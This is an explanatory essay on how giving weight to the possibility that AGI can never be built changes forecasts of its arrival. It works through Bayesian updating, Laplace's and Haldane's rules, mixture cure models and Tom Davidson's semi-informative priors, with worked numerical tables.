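# Whether artificial general intelligence may be impossible, and how that chance changes forecasts of its arrival

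## What "impossible" and "timeline forecast" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Most accounts date the field of artificial intelligence from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, and AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. The conference proposal rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

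Most experts accept the conjecture that AGI can be built, and a minority do not. Forecasters who estimate when AGI will arrive tend to take it for granted, but some assign a probability to the case that nobody can ever build AGI, however long people try. This probability is easy to add to a model but harder to define, because people mean several different things by "impossible" and because its meaning depends on what counts as AGI.

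### The price clause

Tom Davidson's report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, defines AGI as computer programs able to match any human at almost every kind of mental work, without costing more money than the human would. The definition includes both a single system and a collection of narrower systems working together.

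The words about money greatly change what counts as possible, as the history of alchemy shows. Medieval alchemists dreamed of turning lead into gold. Chemistry cannot do this because lead and gold are distinct elements, but nuclear physics can, by knocking three protons out of a lead nucleus, which has 82, to leave the 79 of gold. According to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* (2025), the European laboratory's particle collider makes up to about 89,000 gold nuclei a second in near-miss collisions between lead nuclei. From 2015 to 2018, its four main experiments made about 86 billion of them, which weighed 29 trillionths of a gram in total, and each nucleus broke apart almost at once.

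Whether people can turn lead into gold depends on the method and cost allowed. Physicists can do it, but an alchemist with a furnace never could. Today it can't be done for the market price of gold or less, so no one can profit by selling the gold, but that limit has nothing to do with whether the transformation can happen.

The same distinction already applies to AI systems. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) calculates what several AI agents cost per hour of human software work they replaced. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. The agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, but OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and perhaps too high, and all these models are more than a year old. Still, the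 example shows how a system could be able to do the work but fail Davidson's definition because it costs too much.

Prices usually fall, so most things judged too expensive eventually become affordable. A sceptic who calls AGI impossible because of its cost therefore needs a reason to think the price will always be too high.

Other definitions of AGI set different requirements for cost and ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of forecasts, counted a machine as AGI even if it cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. The machine had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A machine that met this standard at three times the cost of human labour would count as AGI in that survey but fail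 Davidson's test. Other surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some writers define AGI loosely enough to say that it already exists.

### Four kinds of impossibility, and one thing that is not

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, someone who says "AGI will never happen" may be making any of five claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

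In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) considers the popular idea that AGI is a system able to solve any problem. Mathematics rules out such a system, because there are problems no algorithm can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. This barely affects forecasts, since humans cannot solve the halting problem either and Davidson's AGI only has to match humans. Majumdar concludes that anyone who claims a system is general has to specify the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. Majumdar thinks "human-level" is too vague to specify these things, because humans differ so much from one another. To rule out AGI in Davidson's sense, a theorem would have to show that people do something no program can do.

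AGI might be mathematically possible but physically impossible. Tim Dettmers, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, argued in a forum comment that the brain, running on about 20 watts, packs its computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer ever will. Silicon packed that tightly would overheat, he argued, and even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it. *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which he wrote in December 2025, also starts from the fact that computation is physical. Even if he is right about density, a computer does not have to fit inside a skull, and a building full of chips can make up in size what it lacks in density. The limit then becomes the cost of space and electricity. For AGI to be physically impossible in a stricter sense, a law of nature would have to rule out the machine itself, and the human brain is evidence against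 such a law because it is a physical object.

It is also possible to believe that machines can think but doubt that digital computers can. If the brain relied heavily on quantum computing, for example, ordinary chips might never match it, and engineers would have to build something else. Dettmers, despite being a sceptic, does not think the brain gets any great computational benefit that way. Davidson's definition of AGI refers to "computer programs", so a machine grown from living neurons would presumably not count, even if it could do every job a person can. A forecaster who mainly cares about the consequences for society may want to count it anyway, and should decide that before choosing a probability.

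Limits on computing power and data could also make AGI impossible. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the necessary computation grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic budget can keep pace. A suitable program might well exist, but finding it would be intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) disputes the proof. Whether or not the proof holds, this sort of impossibility resembles Davidson's price clause, because it depends on what a civilisation could ever pay for.

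The remaining claim is that people could build AGI but never will. Governments might ban it and enforce the ban, a war or other catastrophe might end the research, or funding might go elsewhere. AGI would still be possible in these cases, but it would never arrive, just as if it were impossible. Careful forecasters can overlook this distinction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed that they did not. The group now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes bans and loss of interest.

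The weight on impossibility is the probability a forecaster gives to AGI being impossible to build, whether because of mathematics, physics, the limits of digital computers or the resources required. The weight on "never" also includes the chance that AGI is possible but nobody builds it. Someone who puts 5% on impossibility and 10% on "possible but never built" has a weight on "never" of 15%. If the world's governments signed a strict and credible ban tomorrow, that person should raise their weight on "never" but keep their weight on impossibility at 5%.

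### A forecast is a curve

A timeline forecast gives, for each future year, the probability that AGI exists by then, though people often quote it as a single year. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* describes how forecasters make one by spreading probability over the possible arrival dates, starting either from a detailed view of how AI works or, as Davidson did, from near-ignorance about it.

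A timeline forecast is like 100 counters spread over a row of boxes, one for each year, with more counters in the years when AGI is more likely to arrive. Adding them up from left to right gives the cumulative probability, the chance that AGI has arrived by a given year, which starts near zero and can never fall. One more box, labelled "never", is left out of this total. If it holds 15 counters, the cumulative probability levels off at 85%, however many years the forecast covers.

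Davidson's basic models give no probability to AGI being impossible. In all of them, the probability that AGI has arrived approaches 100% if research inputs keep growing without limit, though this may take a very long time. Davidson recognised this as a gap and, in the central estimate, gave 10% of the initial weight to AGI being impossible.

For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the survey panel would agree that AGI exists. If that does happen, the experts' median answers put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, rising to 80% by the end of the century. These figures are approximate, because medians from separate questions need not multiply exactly. By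 these figures, even though the median date is 2050 if AGI arrives this century, AGI is more likely than not to be absent in 2050, and the overall chance passes 50% only in the later 2050s.

The survey's other 20% includes the chances that AGI arrives after 2100, that it is impossible, that it is possible but never built, and that it exists but the panel cannot agree that it does. The 20% is therefore only a rough upper limit on the probability that the median expert gives to impossibility.

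A line may also stop short of 100% because the forecast doesn't extend far enough into the future. One forecaster in the AI Futures Project's update gave a 60% chance that an "automated coder" would arrive by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. Here too 20% is left over, but the line is still rising in 2035, and the two figures don't show whether it later levels off.

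### Updating while you wait

Forecasters use Bayes' rule to revise their weights as evidence comes in. The probability before accounting for a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses an example that suits AGI rather well.

A tourist is waiting for a bus in a foreign city at 11:30 at night. Buses come every half hour if they are still running, and the tourist knows that 60% of the city's routes run this late. There is no timetable, so if the bus is running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute slots before midnight. By 11:45, no bus has come.

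An empty road was certain if the service has stopped, but had a probability of one half if it is running, because half of its slots have gone by. Dividing 1 by 1/2 gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of "stopped". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds, so the odds of stopped to running change from 40:60 to 80:60. The chance that the bus is running drops from 60% to about 43%. At 11:55 the likelihood ratio is 6, the odds are 240:60, and the chance is 20%.

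Counting gives the same answer without the formula. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* treats a similar puzzle, about a letter that may or may not be in a desk, by adding imaginary locked drawers for the cases where the letter went astray. The bus puzzle needs four imaginary slots after midnight in addition to its six real ones, all equally likely. At 11:45, three real slots have passed. Three of the seven remaining slots are real, so the chance that the bus will still come is 3/7, or about 43%.

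At the bus stop, the chance of catching a bus at all keeps falling, but the chance that one comes in the next five minutes rises, from 10% at the start to 14% at 11:45 and 20% at 11:55. It rises because the wait ends at midnight, which leaves fewer five-minute slots in which the bus could come. AGI research has no fixed end, so whether the chance of AGI arriving in the coming year rises or falls after a long wait depends on how long the forecaster assumes AGI would take if it is possible.

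Every year without AGI is some evidence that it is impossible. How strong that evidence is depends on how confidently one expected AGI by now if it were possible. Someone who thought in 1956 that it would take a thousand years has learned very little from the first seventy, while someone who expected it by 1980 has learned a lot. Progress in AI systems is evidence that AGI is possible, and there has been a good deal of progress.

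This leaves two separate questions. The first, which is arithmetic, is how much a given probability that AGI is impossible, such as 10%, lowers the chance of AGI in the next few years or by 2100, and how that probability itself changes as the years pass. The second is what probability the evidence supports.

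## The arithmetic of a weight on impossibility

Someone who puts 10% on AGI being impossible needs a single multiplication to work that doubt into a timeline forecast. Call the weight on impossibility today w. Call the forecast given possibility F(T), meaning the probability that AGI exists by year T if AGI is possible. In the impossible case AGI never exists, so that case adds nothing, and

probability of AGI by year T = (1 − w) × F(T)

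A 10% weight on impossibility reduces each forecast by a tenth. A 2% chance of AGI in the next few years becomes 1.8%, a 50% chance by mid-century becomes 45%, and a 90% chance by 2200 becomes 81%. The reduction grows from 0.2 to 9 percentage points because the original forecasts are higher for later dates.

If someone expects AGI to take centuries, a modest weight on impossibility hardly changes their forecast for the next few years. It matters sooner to someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 if it is possible, because a 10% weight on impossibility lowers that chance by eight points, to 72%.

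The forecast that assumes AGI is possible must not already include doubts about whether it is. A forecaster who has lowered 50% to 45% because AGI might be impossible, and then multiplies by 0.9, has counted the same doubt twice.

### The same formula in medicine

Medical statisticians have used this formula for decades. Their standard models of how long it takes for something to happen to a patient, such as the return of a cancer, assume that it will eventually happen to everyone. But some patients are cured and will never relapse. The usual way to account for them is the "mixture cure model", which *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) traces to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952.

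The model splits patients into those who will never relapse and those who eventually will. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) writes it as S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t), where S(t) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time t, 1 − p is the share who never will, and S_u(t) is the share of the others who have not relapsed by time t. If 30% of patients never relapse and half of the others have relapsed after five years, 30% + 35% = 65% have not relapsed, and that share never drops below 30% however much time passes.

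A survival model in which some patients are cured also fits AGI if its arrival stands in for relapse, and the probability w that it is impossible stands in for the cured share. The probability that AGI arrives by time T is then (1 − w) × F(T), where F(T) is the probability that it arrives by T if it is possible. *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) calls the part of the model for whether the event can happen to a patient the "incidence model", and the part for when it happens to those at risk the "latency model".

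Forecasters can borrow the cure model's formula, but they don't have the evidence that medicine uses to fill it in. A hospital with thousands of patients can watch the survival curve flatten and estimate the cured share from the height at which it settles. Nobody can observe whether one particular patient is cured, which is why *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* recommends the model for describing groups and not for classifying individuals. AGI is like a single patient, so its "cured share" is a degree of belief that a forecaster has to base on arguments and comparison with other technologies.

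AGI may also be possible but never built. Medical statisticians deal with a similar case when a patient dies of something unrelated before the cancer can return, which they call a competing risk. A world war or an enforced ban would be a competing risk for AGI, and would change a forecast differently than impossibility does.

For example, suppose that AGI is possible and has a 1% chance of arriving each year, and that each year there is also a 0.25% chance that something ends AI research for good. AGI then arrives before research ends about 80% of the time, so its eventual probability falls from 100% to 80%. Its probability over the first ten years falls only from 9.6% to 9.5%. If we instead remove the risk of research ending and put a 20% weight on AGI being impossible, the eventual probability is also 80%, but the ten-year probability falls to 7.6%.

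### Laplace's rule and the first-trial probability

The multiplication has to use today's weight on impossibility, which depends on how surprising it is that AGI hasn't arrived yet. To measure that surprise, a forecaster needs a specific forecast that assumes AGI is possible. The simplest comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. This person assumes that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but has no idea what it is, so they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun rises tomorrow. This "rule of succession" gives the same result as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise.

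Applying the rule to AGI means treating each year of research as a trial that might have produced it. Between 1956 and 2020 there were 64 trials and no successes. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives a chance of 1/66 that the next year succeeds. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%. That puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 20%.

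Davidson works through this calculation to reject it. Under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth, who had no trials to go on, should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. Because the rule starts out far too optimistic, it will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

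Davidson repairs Laplace's rule by choosing the chance of success on the first trial instead of accepting one half. If this chance is 1/g, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and b = g − 1 imaginary failures. Laplace's rule is the case where g = 2 and b = 1.

After some number of failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is the number of failures so far, real and imaginary, divided by the number of trials so far, real and imaginary. For the first trial this is b/(b + 1), for the second it is (b + 1)/(b + 2), and so on. To get the chance that the first n trials all fail, multiply these together:

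b/(b + 1) × (b + 1)/(b + 2) × … × (b + n − 1)/(b + n) = b/(b + n)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, b is 299. The chance of failure through the first century of research is 299/399, or 75%, and it falls to one half after 299 years. This is a much more sensible starting point for an ambitious technology. Being able to choose the first-trial probability also solves the problem with months and years, because a forecaster who wants a 25% chance of success in the first century can pick a smaller probability for a shorter trial.

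The repaired rule keeps one fault of Laplace's rule, because the chance of unbroken failure, b/(b + n), still shrinks towards zero as n grows. With b at 299, it is 9% after 2,990 years and 1% after 29,900 years. This is why AGI always arrives eventually in Davidson's basic models, and making the first trial a million times harder only delays it.

The problem is that spreading probability smoothly over every chance of success between 0 and 1 gives zero probability to any single exact value, including 0. This starting assumption therefore rules out, before any evidence, that AGI is impossible, even though it seems open-minded about how hard AGI is.

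### A separate lump for "never"

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone forecast AGI, because "every trial fails" has the same form as a scientific law such as "every apple tree bears apples, if it bears anything". The British philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that Laplace's reasoning almost never makes a law probable. Under that reasoning, if m members of a population of n have been examined and all obey the law, the probability that the whole population does is only (m + 1)/(n + 1). If 100 of 1,000 trees have been examined, that is about 10%. In *The Relation Between Induction and Probability* (1920), Broad concluded that such assumptions cannot justify strong belief in any law, or even in a prediction a few steps ahead.

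Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, thought this result "preposterous", as Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. Between 1919 and 1923, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch published a solution. They gave the law its own lump of probability at the start, separate from the probability spread over the ways it could be false. The lump does not shrink as the population grows, so a run of confirming cases can make the law very probable without anyone checking nearly every tree.

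In 1932 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the probability that an event nobody has ever seen is impossible. Let k be the initial probability that the event is impossible, and spread the rest evenly over every possible frequency, as Laplace did. After n observations without the event, the probability that it is impossible is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). This approaches 1 as n grows, for any k above zero. If k is 1%, the probability reaches about 40% after 64 observations without the event.

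With a chosen first-trial probability the climb is slower. If AGI is impossible, n failures in a row are certain. If it is possible, their probability is b/(b + n). The likelihood ratio in favour of impossibility is therefore (b + n)/b, or 1 + n/b, a general form that Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) give in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Putting it into Bayes' rule turns a starting weight w into

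weight after n failures = w(b + n)/(b + wn)

Setting b to 1 gives Haldane's formula again.

One of Haldane's examples shows how much depends on b. He wrote that there were good but inconclusive reasons to believe that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1, and that scientists knew of very large samples containing no such atom. He read the paper to the Cambridge Philosophical Society in December 1931, and within weeks the chemist Harold Urey and two colleagues announced that they had discovered heavy hydrogen, which has an atomic weight of about 2.01.

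Roughly one hydrogen atom in 6,400 in seawater is heavy, so a sample of 1,000 atoms will usually contain no heavy ones. Yet Haldane's formula, starting from a 1% probability that heavy hydrogen is impossible, raises it to 91% after 1,000 ordinary atoms in a row. The formula spreads the rest of the probability evenly over the possible frequencies, which amounts to assuming that heavy hydrogen, if it exists, is probably common. That assumption makes rare things look impossible. A forecaster who assumes that AGI, if possible, would have come quickly could make the same mistake.

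### A slow forecast, worked in full

This example uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, which is Davidson's central estimate, and a 20% weight on impossibility in 1956. Of 1,000 histories that looked equally likely that year, AGI is impossible in 200 and possible in 800.

By 2020, after 64 trials, AGI has arrived in 64/363 of the 800 histories in which it is possible, or 141. People in 2020 can rule those out, which leaves 659 histories in which AGI is possible but hasn't arrived and all 200 in which it is impossible. The weight on impossibility is now 200/859, or 23%, as Davidson also found.

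AGI arrives within the next 16 years in about 28 of the 659 histories. If AGI is possible, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is 28/659, or 4.2%. With the weight on impossibility, the chance is 28/859, or 3.2%. The same method works for any other date.

| Counted from 2020 | Given possibility | With the weight on impossibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 1 point |
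| AGI by 2100 | 18% | 14% | 4 points |
| AGI ever | 100% | 77% | 23 points |
| Median wait | 363 years | 679 years | 316 years |

Allowing for impossibility lowers the probability of AGI by any given date by the same proportion, 23%. It also nearly doubles the median wait, the time until the chance of AGI reaches one half. If AGI is possible, the median is 2383, when half of the 659 possible histories have produced it. When the 200 impossible histories are also counted, AGI has to arrive in half of all 859, which is 65% of the possible ones. Reaching that share takes until 2699 because, under this prior, each year without AGI slightly lowers the chance that it arrives the next year.

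A forecaster who gives impossibility a weight above 50% has no median year for AGI's arrival. At 60%, for example, they think AGI has at most a 40% chance of ever arriving, so there is no year by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. Asked for a median date, they can only truthfully answer "never", even though they may think AGI has a fair chance of arriving this century.

In this example failure is weak evidence of impossibility, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives the first 64 years only an 18% chance of success. Failure in those years raised the weight on impossibility by three percentage points, and counting the six years from 2021 to 2026 as failures brings it only to 23.6%. The weight would not reach 50% until 2853, after 897 years of failure.

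The effect of 64 failures on a 20% weight on impossibility depends heavily on the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/1000, the weight rises to just 21%, but if it is 1/10, the weight rises to 67%. These calculations use only the number of years, so a year of striking progress in AI counts the same as a year in which nothing happened.

### A fast forecast

Many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than a first-trial probability of 1/300 would suggest. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 puts a 5% weight on AGI being impossible. If it is possible, the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 80% by 2040 and 95% by 2060.

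| Year | AGI by then, given possibility | AGI by then, with the 5% weight | Weight on impossibility if the year ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 2040 | 80% | 76% | 21% |
| 2060 | 95% | 90% | 51% |

The weight makes little difference at first. If the probability between 2030 and 2040 is spread evenly, the median date moves back by less than a year.

The weight on impossibility itself changes quickly as years pass without AGI. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% weight on impossibility and thinks that, if AGI is possible, there is a 20% chance it won't arrive by the end of 2040. If 2040 ends without AGI, all 5 percentage points on "impossible" remain, but only 19 of the 95 on "possible" do. The weight on impossibility is now 5/24, or 21%. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2060, only 4.75 of the 95 points remain, and the weight rises to 51%.

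A forecaster with long timelines who also puts 5% on impossibility at the end of 2026, but uses the prior from the previous example, would reach only 5.4% by the end of 2060. The believer in short timelines would learn far more from the same 34 years without AGI, and so has more reason to record the weight in advance.

Optimists about AGI will not necessarily become sceptics if it fails to arrive. The jump to 51% assumes that the forecaster considers only two possibilities, that AGI comes fast or that it is impossible. A third is that AGI is possible but much harder than it looked. Suppose the forecaster in 2026 puts 80% on the fast forecast, 15% on this slow one and 5% on impossibility. If 2060 ends without AGI, the fast forecast keeps 4 of its 80 percentage points, the slow forecast keeps nearly 14 of its 15, and impossibility keeps all 5. Rescaled to total 100%, the weight on impossibility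 is 22% and the weight on the slow forecast is 60%, so most of the weight lost by the fast forecast has moved to the slow one.

In practice the third idea is usually the natural one, since people who predict a technology too early have mostly misjudged its difficulty. A forecaster who leaves it out will treat long waits as much stronger evidence of impossibility than they are. Haldane's prediction about hydrogen went wrong in the same way.

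### Why the weight has to move

Davidson found that keeping a fixed weight on impossibility, say 10%, is self-contradictory. He had at first suspected that this method, which may seem simpler, might be the better one.

The proof involves a red button that may make a popping sound when pressed. Alex gives a 50% chance to the theory that each press has a 50% chance of making a pop, and 50% to the theory that the button never pops. Alex refuses to change these weights, whatever happens.

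Since Alex puts 50% on "never", the chance that the button ever pops can be at most 50%. But Alex's estimates for individual presses imply a higher chance. The first press has a 25% chance of a pop, half of one half. If it is silent, Alex doesn't change the weights, so the second press also has a 25% chance, and so does the third if the second is silent. The chance that all three are silent is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance of a pop in the first three presses. A bookmaker could exploit this contradiction by offering Alex bets that each seem fair but together are certain to lose money.

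Updating the weights after each silent press removes the contradiction. The weight on the working button falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press and to 1/5 after two. The chance of a pop is therefore 1/4 on the first press, 1/6 on the second if the first was silent, and 1/10 on the third if the first two were silent. Together these give a 44% chance of at least one pop. Working from the theories directly gives the same answer, because a working button has a 7/8 chance of popping at least once in three presses, and half of 7/8 is 44%.

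AGI forecasts go wrong in the same way. If a forecaster fixes the weight on impossibility at 23% in the slow forecast from 2020 and chains the yearly chances together up to 2100, the result is 14.2% instead of the correct 13.9%, a difference nobody would notice. Over longer periods, however, the chained probability approaches 100%, even though the forecaster gave a 23% chance that AGI would never arrive.

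For the fast forecast, the error becomes serious within decades. If 2040 passes without AGI, a forecaster who keeps the weight on impossibility at 5% will give AGI a 71% chance of arriving by 2060, instead of the correct 59%.

A forecast made today uses the same weight on impossibility for every future year, because F(T), the forecast given possibility, already allows for all the years before T that might pass without AGI. Once some of those years have passed and the forecaster makes a new forecast, both the weight and the forecast given possibility have to change. Combining the 20% weight from 1956 with a forecast that already takes account of the failures up to 2020 mixes two dates, and gives 3.4% for AGI by 2036 instead of 3.2%.

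### Why neither 0 nor 1 is a sensible weight

Forecasters who assume that AGI can be built give impossibility a weight of zero. That is a reasonable shortcut for the next few years if the true weight is small. But no evidence can change a weight of zero, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. After ten thousand years of failure, such a forecaster would still be certain that AGI is possible and would only have moved the expected date back.

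A weight of 1 is just as rigid in the other direction. Someone who holds it would have to deny that any machine was AGI, whatever the machine did.

The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's letter of August 1650 begging the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended giving even the idea that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, such as one in a million, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

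The rule makes an exception for statements that are true or false by logic alone, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Even a valid proof that no program can match human thinking doesn't qualify, because a reader could misjudge whether each step is sound or whether the definitions fit the machines that engineers are trying to build. An argument for impossibility can therefore justify a high weight, but not a weight of 1.

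A forecaster needs to give impossibility only a very small probability to avoid being stuck at zero. Someone who holds the fast forecast and puts a one-in-a-thousand chance on impossibility would be at 2% if 2060 ended without AGI. That is still small, but it is twenty times the starting figure and can keep rising as more years pass without AGI.

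## How published forecasting models have used the weight

The slow forecast above takes its first-trial probability of 1/300 and its 20% starting weight on impossibility from Davidson's report of March 2021, the fullest published example of a forecast that explicitly includes such a weight. His central estimate starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, and gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other well-known forecasts include no such weight, and one of them still gives AGI a far lower probability.

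### A forecast that ignores what AI can do

Davidson asks what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a short bulletin each year. The bulletin gives the number of AI researchers and the amount of computation they used, and confirms that nobody has built AGI yet, but it gives no other information about what AI systems can do.

This person can still use common sense and the history of technology. They know that a serious scientific field set out in 1956 to build AGI, and that most relevant experts think it is feasible in principle. They can't use researchers' predictions of when AGI will arrive, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, or estimates of how much computation AGI needs. Davidson also excludes "claims about physical limits, or theorems from computer science".

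That last exclusion covers most arguments that AGI is impossible, so his framework can't take them into account. He chose all his starting weights by intuition. He justified a fairly small weight on impossibility by citing the experts' view and the fact that humans are themselves generally intelligent systems. Readers have to raise the weight themselves if they find an impossibility proof convincing, or lower it if recent AI systems impress them.

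The weight also keeps the method from producing absurd forecasts. Davidson argues that applying the method to the philosopher's stone would require a much earlier start date and a much higher weight on impossibility, which would give a suitably tiny chance of success.

Besides that weight, a forecast in Davidson's framework depends on the first-trial probability, the number of imaginary successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. The first-trial probability matters most. The number of imaginary successes, which Laplace's rule sets at one, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson considers anything from a half to one reasonable. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/364 with one imaginary success and 1/428 with half a success. The start date determines which failures count.

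If a trial is a calendar year, a year of work by ten people counts as much as a year of work by ten thousand. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation ever used to develop an AI system. He assumed that AI research grows by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole between 1930 and 2014. Each calendar year of AI research then contains about two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 8%. Trials based on computation raise it to about 15%, because computation has become much cheaper and developers are spending much more on it.

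### Three sets of starting weights

Davidson combined these definitions into a cautious forecast, a central one and an aggressive one, each with its own weight on impossibility.

| | Low-end | Central | High-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-year trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
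| Starting weight on computation trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The three forecasts differ for several reasons, and the weight on impossibility is one of the least important. In the low-end forecast, that weight grows from 20% to only about 21% by 2020. Without it, the unrounded chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 1.7% instead of 1.3%. The forecast is low mainly because it uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, which amounts to assuming, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take about a thousand years.

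In Davidson's central forecast, the 10% weight on AGI being impossible grows to roughly 13% by 2020, if we reconstruct it from his inputs. A reader who was certain that AGI is possible but otherwise agreed with him would put about 9% on AGI by 2036 instead of 8%, and 23% on AGI by 2100 instead of 20%. As of 2020, the probabilities are about 20% that AGI arrives this century, 13% that it is impossible, and 67% that it is possible but arrives after 2100. Most of his doubt that AGI will arrive this century comes from the possibility that it may be very hard to build.

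Davidson noted that if the state of AI in 2020 was enough to rule out AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%. 2025 has now ended, so 4.6% is closer to what his method implies today. That figure still leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do since 2020, which many forecasters would consider the most important evidence.

### What a 20% weight does by itself

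To isolate the effect of the weight, Davidson compared no weight on impossibility with a starting weight of 20%, one rule at a time. The results for calendar-year trials, counted from 1956, include the 1/300 case from the previous section.

| First-trial probability | Weight on impossibility by 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, with that weight | AGI by 2036, no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
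| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Without the weight, a forecaster who thinks AGI is easier, and so sets a higher first-trial probability, always gets a higher chance of it arriving by 2036. With the weight, raising the first-trial probability increases that chance to about 8%, then lowers it. A higher first-trial probability makes AGI more likely in the coming years if it is possible, but it also makes 64 years of failure stronger evidence that AGI is impossible.

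There are again 1,000 histories, and AGI is impossible in 200 of them. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, about 486 of the other 800 reach 2020 without AGI, and AGI arrives by 2036 in 43 of those. Counting the 200 impossible histories, that is 43 out of 686, or 6.3%. If the first-trial probability is 1/10, 99 of the 800 reach 2020 without AGI, and AGI arrives by 2036 in 18 of those. That is about twice the share as before, but counting the 200 impossible histories, it is 18 out of 299, or 5.9%.

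We can find exactly where the peak lies. With b imaginary failures, as before, the chance of AGI by 2036 in this test is

12.8b / ((b + 80)(b + 12.8))

With a 20% starting weight on AGI being impossible, the chance of AGI by 2036 under this rule is 12.8b / ((b + 80)(b + 12.8)), where the first-trial probability is 1/(b + 1). The 12.8 in the numerator is 80% of the 16 years ahead, and the 12.8 in the denominator is 20% of the 64 years already past. The chance is largest when b is 32, the square root of 80 × 12.8, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/33. Anyone who uses this rule with a 20% starting weight therefore cannot get above 8.2%, however easy they think AGI would be if it were possible. With a 10% starting weight the maximum is about 11%.

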